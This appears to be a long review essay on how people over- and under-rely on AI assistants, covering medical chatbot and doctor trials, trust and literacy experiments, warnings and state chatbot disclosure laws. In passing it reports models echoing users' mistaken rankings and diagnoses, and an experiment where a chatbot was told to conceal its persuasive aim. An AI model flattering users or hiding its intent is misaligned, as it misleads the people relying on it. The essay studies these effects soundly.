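In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use Codex, OpenAI's model for code at the time. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. In the group with the assistant, people who trusted it less and put more work into their requests left fewer security flaws.

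Another experiment from the same period found much less harm. In *Lost at C* (2023), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping-list program in C. Those with an AI assistant introduced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. The participants, tasks and models differed, so the two results need not conflict.

Both studies are too old to show how safe AI-written code is now. They tested early models on short exercises, and coding agents today can write and run whole programs. The mismatch Perry and colleagues found may still matter, because someone who wrongly believes a program is secure has little reason to review it before other people use it.

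## Experiments on under-reliance and on poor teamwork with a model

People can also benefit too little from a model that can answer correctly. Some reject its advice, while others leave out facts it needs or can't tell which of its suggestions is good. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give the same case to a person, to a model, and to the two together.

### Two losses in a medical conversation

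In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions. Most participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ at least once. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

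The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Included in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of its answers, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. It was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions.

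The first loss, from about 95% to 69% on average, happened because the models often didn't get all the relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the important details. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people mainly asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply.

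The scenarios contained enough information for the models to do well, and participants could have passed it all on. People who think of a chatbot as like a doctor may expect it to ask about anything missing. That mistaken belief would explain the short messages, but the experiment didn't measure what participants expected. They may instead not have known which symptoms mattered.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Bean and colleagues point out that users have trouble forming an accurate mental model of a system when small changes in wording alter its answers this much.

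The second loss, from 69% to under 34.5%, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Users were therefore often right to drop a suggestion. They could have raised their scores by listing every condition the model mentioned, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. But a longer list wouldn't have helped them decide whether to call an ambulance. The experiment also didn't record what people thought before they consulted the model, so it can't show how many started with the right idea and abandoned it because of the model.

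The choice of action matters more for a patient's safety, and here the gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller. The models alone chose the best action 56.3% of the time on average, while the people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. GPT-4o scored 64.7% alone, so its users would have done much better if they had described the whole case and followed its advice. Llama 3 scored 48.8% alone, and the difference between its score and its users' was small enough to be due to chance.

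Two participants who explained their choices seemed to treat the model as a person whose manner showed how far to trust it. One of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant seems to have held back information out of caution, to test whether the model's suggestions fitted what it had not been told. In the transcript, this would look like the mistake that the others made.

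The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on each scenario did not predict how well real people did on it. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly. A health service that chooses a chatbot by its exam scores may therefore be mistaken about how much it will help patients.

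### Newer models and better interviews

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would do better too. Later studies have tested parts of the process of getting from symptoms to a decision.

The first loss seems to shrink when the model leads the interview. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini models. The users described their own symptoms instead of playing a part. One chatbot let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer products do. The other four asked follow-up questions before listing possible diagnoses, and their lists were about 28% more accurate on average. Accuracy did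 not clearly depend on whether the questions came from a standard medical interview or were chosen by the model.

This result suggests that a company can fix much of the problem without teaching users anything. Users who expect the chatbot to ask for the information it needs are no longer mistaken once the company builds it to ask. However, the user-guided chatbot in the study ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also old. Breda and colleagues could check the model's diagnoses only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. They also scored the model's list of five possible diagnoses rather than what the user concluded from it, so the study doesn't measure the second loss.

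Tests of newer models have mostly left out the human user. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how urgently a patient needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time when they had to pick from fixed options, as in an exam, and 70.1% when they could reply freely to messages written like a patient's. The models may therefore be somewhat better in conversation than exam-style tests suggest. But the researchers wrote the messages, and real patients may leave out different details.

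Other remarks in a patient's message can also affect the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the cases that required an emergency department, the product advised people to see someone within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice changed much more often when the message mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, usually becoming less urgent. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as an independent judge might include such a remark without realising it could influence the answer.

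It is therefore unclear whether the whole gap persists in 2026. Better interviews reduce the first loss, but people may still struggle to choose among a newer model's suggestions. If most of those suggestions are now correct, the choice among them matters less, and a person who rejects one is more likely to be under-relying on the model.

### Doctors working with a model

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis, so they should avoid both losses more easily. But the first well-known trial found little benefit from giving them a model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to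 chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors may have rejected good advice, but the trial supports other explanations too. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt mattered, because they had refined theirs over several attempts and the doctors wrote their own. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Doctors earned points for listing findings for and against each of three diagnoses, and anything they left out scored zero. The final diagnosis was worth only two points. A model can fill in every box in seconds, while the doctors who had access to it spent about nine minutes on each case.

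*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors, but changed how they worked with GPT-4. A long set of standing instructions made GPT-4 compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Doctors answered before the model in one group and after it in the other. Both groups scored higher than doctors without AI, and neither group's scores clearly differed from those of the model alone.

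Doctors in Pakistan gained more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which 58 doctors took a course on AI and then worked on cases, some with a language model and some without. The table compares the three trials, using medians for Goh and colleagues and averages for the others.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
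|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the doctors worked with the model, because GPT-4 did about as well alone as it had in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but about 39% of these doctors used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial, so they may have been better at using it or more willing to accept its advice. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered before the model did, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. A second look can't explain the results of the other group, who saw the model's answer before writing their own.

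Both groups in the Pakistan trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that training helped. Doctors there also scored much lower without AI than the American doctors did, so they had more room to improve. Other trials support the idea that people gain more when they know less about the problem. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the top diagnoses were correct among students with a model, compared with 32.4% among those without one. One case was a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85% of the students with a model identified. None of the students without one did, so a student who refused to use the model would probably have missed the diagnosis.

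*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* also found that access to GPT-4o improved doctors' performance in a trial with 249 participants in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which doctors with a model did better on average than doctors alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied with the model and the type of case, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. Still, a hospital that rejected language models because of the 2024 result would now be relying on outdated evidence.

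The model alone scored highest in all three trials in the table, although the difference was not clear in the trial by Everett and colleagues. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors with or without AI at five cognitive tasks. They said this is "unsettling but seems probable". If they are right, a doctor who overrules the AI at one of these tasks will make the result worse more often than better.

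The comparison favors the model, though, because someone had already examined the patients and written up the cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors reached their final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's account alone. Getting that account is a large part of diagnosis, and many of the patients in Bean and colleagues' experiment went wrong at this step. A model that scores 92% on a doctor's notes may therefore score lower with a patient.

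### When the model misleads a doctor

Following the model more often would also mean following more of its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given the unaltered recommendations.

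Three of these doctors' six recommendations were unaltered, so their average score understates the effect of the altered ones. If they scored 84.9% on the three unaltered cases, they must have scored about 62% on the other three. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so some of the fall may have come from losing useful help and some from believing a false diagnosis. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have partly protected its students, though it clearly didn't protect them completely.

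Everett and colleagues planted no errors in their trial, and compared doctors' answers from before and after they saw the model's. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Most of the drops were a single point, but the trial doesn't show how serious they would have been for a patient.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed more cases correctly with an AI's help, but they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one that the AI suggested. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a misleading answer often kept their first diagnosis or replaced it with a worse one, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. That study's estimates are very imprecise, so the size of the effect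 is highly uncertain.

Doctors can also bias the model's answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the model answered first, and in 48% when it had the doctor's answers, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. The sample was small, with 29 cases in each group, but the difference is large. A doctor who shares a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may take the model's agreement as confirmation, when the model is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. The doctor can avoid this by asking the model before revealing a diagnosis, though the model's answer may then influence the doctor.

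### Distrust of advice from AI

Participants in these experiments were usually willing to consult a model, and Bean and colleagues required most of theirs to do so. Outside the laboratory, people who distrust AI may never consult one. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at one clinic, patients gave a median rating of 5 for their confidence in doctors' recommendations and 2 for their confidence in those of language models. They also gave a median of 5 to doctors who used a model, so they seem to have objected to the absence of a doctor rather than to the technology.

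In a 2024 study that Bean and colleagues cite, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed people the same medical advice but varied what they said about its source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had helped write it, even alongside a doctor. Since the advice was the same, the label must have caused the difference. A patient who reacts this way could reject good advice after being truthfully told that AI helped write it.

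People don't necessarily act on such ratings. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones. A reader judging a short text has little information besides the label, while a chatbot can answer objections and keep arguing. Distrust may therefore matter most before a conversation begins, when people decide whether to ask a chatbot at all.

Distrust can also come from seeing a system fail. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it, even when the algorithm had made better forecasts. They called this "algorithm aversion". Their work predates today's chatbots, but parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment also avoided a generally accurate childcare chatbot after seeing it make strange mistakes.

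Low trust is sometimes justified. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, a survey of US residents published in February 2025, found that most people turned to search engines first for health questions and considered them more useful than language models. The control group in Bean and colleagues' experiment relied largely on web search and did better than the people with a chatbot. Ordinary users may have been sensible to prefer a search engine to the chatbots available in 2024, even though the models contained more medical knowledge than users could get out of them.

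### Beliefs formed with older models

A belief about chatbots that was accurate in 2024 can lead to under-reliance two years later. People who gave up on chatbots after a few bad answers don't see how much they have improved. Overestimating a chatbot is easier to correct, because people who use it may notice its mistakes, while people who never use it get no feedback that would correct their belief.

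Trying a newer system seems to make people more willing to use AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share of doctors open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% before the trial to 99% afterwards. But these doctors had volunteered for a study of AI and nearly all were open to it from the start, so the result is weak evidence about people who rejected chatbots years ago. It also doesn't show that the doctors became better at judging when the AI was right. Nearly all of them said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their diagnoses, including some whose scores had fallen.

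To test the effect of outdated beliefs directly, researchers could let some people use an old model and others a new one, then give everyone the same current model and compare how well the two groups use it. The trials with doctors compared those who had a model with those who didn't, so they measured the benefit of access, not the harm from outdated beliefs. Dietvorst and colleagues' result suggests that early failures could leave people too distrustful, but it doesn't show whether the distrust would last for years or disappear after one good answer.

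News about research can leave readers with an outdated view of language models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reported Bean and colleagues' results in February 2026, about 16 months after the last participant had finished. In the study, people using three older models identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, though the models had mentioned one about twice as often. The article described "the drop in chatbots' performance" between the laboratory and real-world conditions, and a reader could easily conclude that chatbots get two diagnoses out of three wrong. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, was more precise in the same article, saying that AI has the medical knowledge "but people struggle to get useful advice from it".

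Readers who take the headline at face value may stop asking chatbots about symptoms. Those who remember Mahdi's explanation may instead describe symptoms more fully and would probably get better advice, though they would still have to judge it.

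## Experiments that change what users believe

Few of the experiments described so far changed what people believed about language models. Most varied the model's answers or tone, so they tested the effect of mistaken beliefs only indirectly.

### Teaching people how an assistant works

The cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues tests an idea from safety engineering, that operators who understand a machine supervise it better. The researchers chose 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and showed each one of two videos. The first lasted about four minutes and explained how to use the assistant. The second lasted about nine minutes and also explained how the assistant worked, for example that a language model produces the suggestions and the program filters them. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they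 pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the letter, and two in every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

People who watched the longer video wrote letters with more errors per word, as counted by the checking program Grammarly, although Rismani and colleagues had expected fewer. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a letter picked at random from this group would have more errors per word than one from the other group about 68% of the time. The longer-video group also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. As a share of all the suggestions they accepted, the difference was less clear, and one that large would turn up about 8% of the time if the videos had no effect. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters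 scored about the same for relevance, flow and tone.

The estimate is very imprecise because each group had only 24 people. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. A pilot with eight people also found a difference in the opposite direction. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others.

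The groups also differed in ways unrelated to understanding. The longer-video group had 14 people whose native language was not English, compared with 8 in the other group, and Grammarly counts a writer's own mistakes along with the assistant's. The researchers found no sign that native language explained how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but the check they describe doesn't cover errors in the finished letters. The longer video may also have tired people, or made the assistant seem more capable because there was so much to explain. Showing the other group five extra minutes of video on an unrelated subject would have helped to rule this out.

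The planted mistakes were minor, and most participants noticed that the assistant made them. Some said they accepted a flawed suggestion and then corrected it. A person who leaves a misspelling in a practice letter might still catch an invented qualification in a real one. Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that knowing how the assistant worked made people trust it too much. They also suggest that people may have cared more about finishing quickly than about polish.

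The experiment gives stronger evidence that the longer video has no large benefit than that it does harm. If the longer video reduced errors as much as the pilot suggested, a result this far in the opposite direction would be very unlikely. Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers may do more good by building features that show how good a suggestion is or prompt people to reflect than by explaining the system in more depth.

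### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, changed people's beliefs about what kind of thing a language model is. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Each video was under five minutes long and had the same introduction, ending and explanation of how models learn from data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

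The companion video raised average ratings for capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups) and for a set that included having intentions and being self-aware (2.15, compared with 1.62). The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings. But people who watched the tool video trusted models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31), perhaps because people expect tools to work. This result fits poorly with the idea that people trust a chatbot because they credit it with human traits.

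Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to 604 new participants and measured reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional assistant that Kim and colleagues had used. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with explanations that contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it made no clear difference to reliance. In all four groups, participants' answers matched Theta's between 74% and 77% of the time.

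This is the clearest case so far of a belief changing while behaviour stays the same, but the change in belief was small. Even after the companion video, the average rating for capacities such as having intentions was close to the bottom of the scale, so the experiment can't show how someone who is convinced that a chatbot has a mind would act. The experiment also used trivia questions, and a belief that a chatbot cares might matter much less for a question about scuba diving than for a decision to confide in it.

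The machine video did make people more selective, without making them more distrustful. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% across all participants, but agreed with the consistent ones about as often as everyone else. This didn't help them in the experiment, where a contradiction was no sign of a wrong answer. It would probably help with a real chatbot, though people would have fewer chances to benefit because real chatbots contradict themselves much less often than Theta did. The experiment's result conflicts with that of Rismani and colleagues, and it deserves more weight because it comes from about twelve times as many people and from videos of similar length.

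An earlier experiment, described in MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, changed people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives. In this 2023 study, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk for about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support. Beforehand, they told some participants that it cared about their well-being, some that it had no motives and some that it would try to deceive them. Among those told that it cared, 88% believed it, and 79% of those told that it had no motives thought it neutral. Only 44% of those told that it would try to deceive them believed it had bad intentions.

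In one experiment, people told that a chatbot cared rated its advice more highly than people told something else about the same chatbot. They also wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer in turn. The effects were stronger with a chatbot built on GPT-3 than with a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. A belief about a language model can therefore be partly self-confirming, because the model continues whatever conversation the user starts. A user who expects kindness and gets it has learned little about whether the advice is good. The experiment measured ratings and tone, but not whether anyone followed bad advice.

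### Social responses to something people know is a machine

People can treat a machine socially without holding any false belief about it. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people "mindlessly", meaning automatically, apply social rules and expectations to computers. A cue such as praise or a female voice triggers a habit learned with people, even in users who would deny that a computer deserves such treatment. Ferrario and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish this from conscious, or "mindful", anthropomorphism.

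The best-known experiment of this kind, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants 20 facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings (5.6 compared with 4.5), much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks. The participants used computers every day, and many could program. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that everyone responds this way and that "thinking will not make it go away".

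If they are right, AI literacy offers little protection against social reactions to chatbots, because most people already know that a chatbot is only software and react socially out of habit. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…*, a blog post from November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It retells the story of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. The post accepts that people need to know that a chatbot is a mechanism, but argues that the problem is often what they want from it.

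The habit may not be permanent. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, where the original comparison had 20. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. If so, experience can end the habit, which Reeves and Nass thought it could not.

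Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation for the replication's result. People now assume that computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both machines. Both scores are close to the higher of the two original ratings, which fits this explanation quite well, though comparing scores across 30 years and two countries is risky. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the original experiments used simple machines, usually in a single session. Results from a desktop tutor that calls itself "this computer" are a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot that remembers personal details, such as a user's divorce.

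A second reply is that social behaviour differs from over-reliance. Saying "please" to a chatbot does no harm, and a person can do so while checking every figure it gives. The argument from mindlessness is strongest for attachment, because people may know all the relevant facts and still become attached. It is weaker for made-up references, because a reader who doesn't know that chatbots invent them has less reason to look one up. Whether literacy helps therefore depends on what people learn. Most users already know that a chatbot is a machine, but they may learn a lot from being told how it fails.

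### Training

Three trials from 2026 give this second reply some support. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a program in which people play the part of a language model in training. It reports that the 141 people who used the program rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group rated theirs. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, and the researchers suggest that this was because both had learned about AI's limitations. If so, playing the part of a model added little to the drop in trust. A fall in trust is useful only if people had trusted AI too much, and self-rated literacy is weak evidence of understanding, as the Rutgers quiz results suggest.

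Better evidence comes from what people do after training. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students solved science problems with a language model, some of them after a short workshop. The workshop students were less likely to accept a vague prompt and asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was vague, but they were not clearly better at telling vague prompts from precise ones. The workshop seems to have made them more demanding in general, which helps when a model's first answer is poor but wastes some time when it is good.

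Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training users reduces a model's tendency to agree with them. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after a lesson on prompting. After the lesson, the assistant repeated people's mistaken rankings back to them less often and gave better advice, but errors still passed between the person and the assistant. The researchers conclude that training users may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

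This training worked by changing the answers the model gave. People who learn not to reveal their own ranking first get a more independent opinion from the model, even if they become no better at judging it. This gives the training a practical advantage over a lesson in how models generate text, because the user doesn't have to spot the error. But the model's opinion can be independent of the user's and still be wrong. None of these trials shows how long the effects of training last outside a study.

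### Warnings, stated uncertainty and forced pauses

Many chatbots display a standing warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog argues that this is probably not enough to overcome people's tendency to see a mind in a chatbot, but does not test the claim. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students received a similar warning, and many still followed an adviser that had always misled them. The study had no group without a warning, so it cannot show how much the warning helped.

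A standing warning is the same for every answer, so it can only make people more suspicious of all of them. The bookkeeper in the earlier example, who believed the chatbot was 98% accurate, would start checking only if the warning lowered that belief below 94%. A warning that lowered it to 95% would make the belief more accurate but wouldn't change what the bookkeeper did.

Stated uncertainty can vary from one answer to the next, which makes it more useful in principle. Results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that it helps people judge answers when the wording matches the model's own confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues cite other studies in which showing uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI, but they caution that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for earlier, simpler predictive systems. A chatbot that expressed doubt at the wrong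 times would lead people to reject good answers and trust bad ones.

Designers can also slow users down, for example by making them wait before they can accept an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of friction affects reliance. Whether the delay helps depends on what people do with the time. The time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment made no clear difference to reliance, which suggests that more time alone might not help much.

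The bookkeeper who believes in 98% accuracy expects checking a contract to take four minutes longer than accepting the answer. If the software makes everyone wait before accepting, and the bookkeeper can check during the wait, checking becomes quicker only when the wait is longer than four minutes. Few people would put up with that on every contract. A shorter wait could still lead people to check if they simply hadn't thought of it, but not if they firmly believe the answer is right.

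### AI notices

An AI notice corrects one belief, that the user is talking to a person. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Each participant discussed a political issue with a chatbot built on a GPT-5.6 model and instructed to argue for one side with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. A third saw no notice. Another third saw a label before the chat and a banner during it stating that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim.

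| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no measurable effect, and the researchers could rule out all but a small one. Of the people who saw it, 98% remembered it afterwards, but it was not news to them. Even without a notice, 98–99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. An AI notice corrects the belief that one is talking to a human, but that belief is rare and fairly unimportant for persuasion.

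Participants had not known the chatbot's instructions, and reading them halved its influence. This is the strongest evidence from these experiments that changing what people know about a chatbot changes how they respond to it. But the researchers chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. The instructions also included an order to conceal something, which would put most readers on their guard, so a milder statement of purpose might do less. The effect may also fade as people get used to such notices. Less persuasion does not always mean better judgement, because some people who discounted the chatbot's correct facts may have been under-relying on it.

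Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require a plain notice. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure that users are told they are interacting with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU's rules on political advertising, which make advertisers name their sponsors, would be a better model for persuasive chatbots.

In the United States, the main laws on notices cover companion chatbots, which hold continuing and often personal conversations with users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws at the start of September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState, in *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), counts twelve states that passed laws in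 2026 alone, so the total depends on how a companion chatbot law is defined. MultiState reports that all the enacted laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI.

The reminders differ in timing and in who receives them. The table draws on two law firm sources, Morgan Lewis (2026) and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026); Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026); and two more MultiState updates, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* and *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*.

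| State | In force from | Notice to users in general | Notice to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Every three hours in long conversations | No separate interval in these summaries |
| California | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Every three hours, with advice to take a break, if the operator knows the user is a minor |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Every three hours in long conversations | Every hour |

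California and New York have since added rules for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a California law of 10 September 2026 that requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Other measures in the state's package limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A New York law will bar developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human in conversations with children from 1 January 2027, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

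Repeatedly reminding people that a chatbot isn't human is supposed to make them less attached to it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point to studies in which people in relationships with chatbots already knew they weren't talking to a human. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that no human is listening could strengthen the bond it is meant to weaken. It could also distress someone who is already isolated, and they warn that in extreme cases it might contribute to suicidal thoughts.

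The first part of this argument, that attached users learn nothing new from reminders, has good support. The claim that reminders do harm is much less certain, because it rests on a plausible mechanism and very few cases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their label didn't change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, but their participants exchanged only a handful of messages with a political campaign's chatbot. A three-hourly reminder reaches people who have been talking to a companion for three hours. To test the claim of harm, a trial would have to randomly vary the reminders among such users and track their distress and chatbot use. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them, rather than an end to reminders.

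Some of the other duties don't depend on reminding users of what they already know. Advice to take a break or a limit on session length may help even a teenager who is under no illusion about the chatbot. Tobey and colleagues also list bans on misrepresentations about licensed professional services among the laws' common themes, and Orrick reports that Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since 1 July 2026. Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiment could tell that they were talking to an AI, but users can't as easily tell that a chatbot's claim to hold a therapist's licence is false.

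## What chat logs show about mistaken beliefs in everyday use

Chat logs record what people ask for when they choose their own tasks, rather than doing tasks chosen for them in an experiment. Some of those requests make sense only if the chatbot can do something it can't.

### Asking for what the chatbot can't do

O'Brien and colleagues looked for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot. The chatbot had no tools, so it couldn't open web pages, run code or produce anything except text.

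The researchers began with 500 random conversations about Python programming and found signs of a misconception in only 50. They also disagreed about many cases. For example, a user who asks whether a program "works" may think the chatbot can run it or may just want an opinion. They therefore kept only eight kinds of request that were easier to recognise, such as an instruction to read a web page.

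They then searched 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. One language model flagged possible cases using a loose standard, a second rechecked them, and a third applied the final definitions. At least one researcher read every conversation that remained. After removing duplicates and chats partly in other languages, they had 754 conversations, of which 450 contained at least one of the eight kinds of request. In an earlier check, three researchers separately labelled the same 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.72 after they discussed the cases and clarified the rules.

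The 450 conversations are about 4% of those searched. The models probably missed some requests of this kind, so the true share may be higher. But some users were probably just testing the chatbot, and others may have pasted in homework without thinking about what it required. O'Brien and colleagues flagged 27% of the requests for images and other non-text output as possible coursework.

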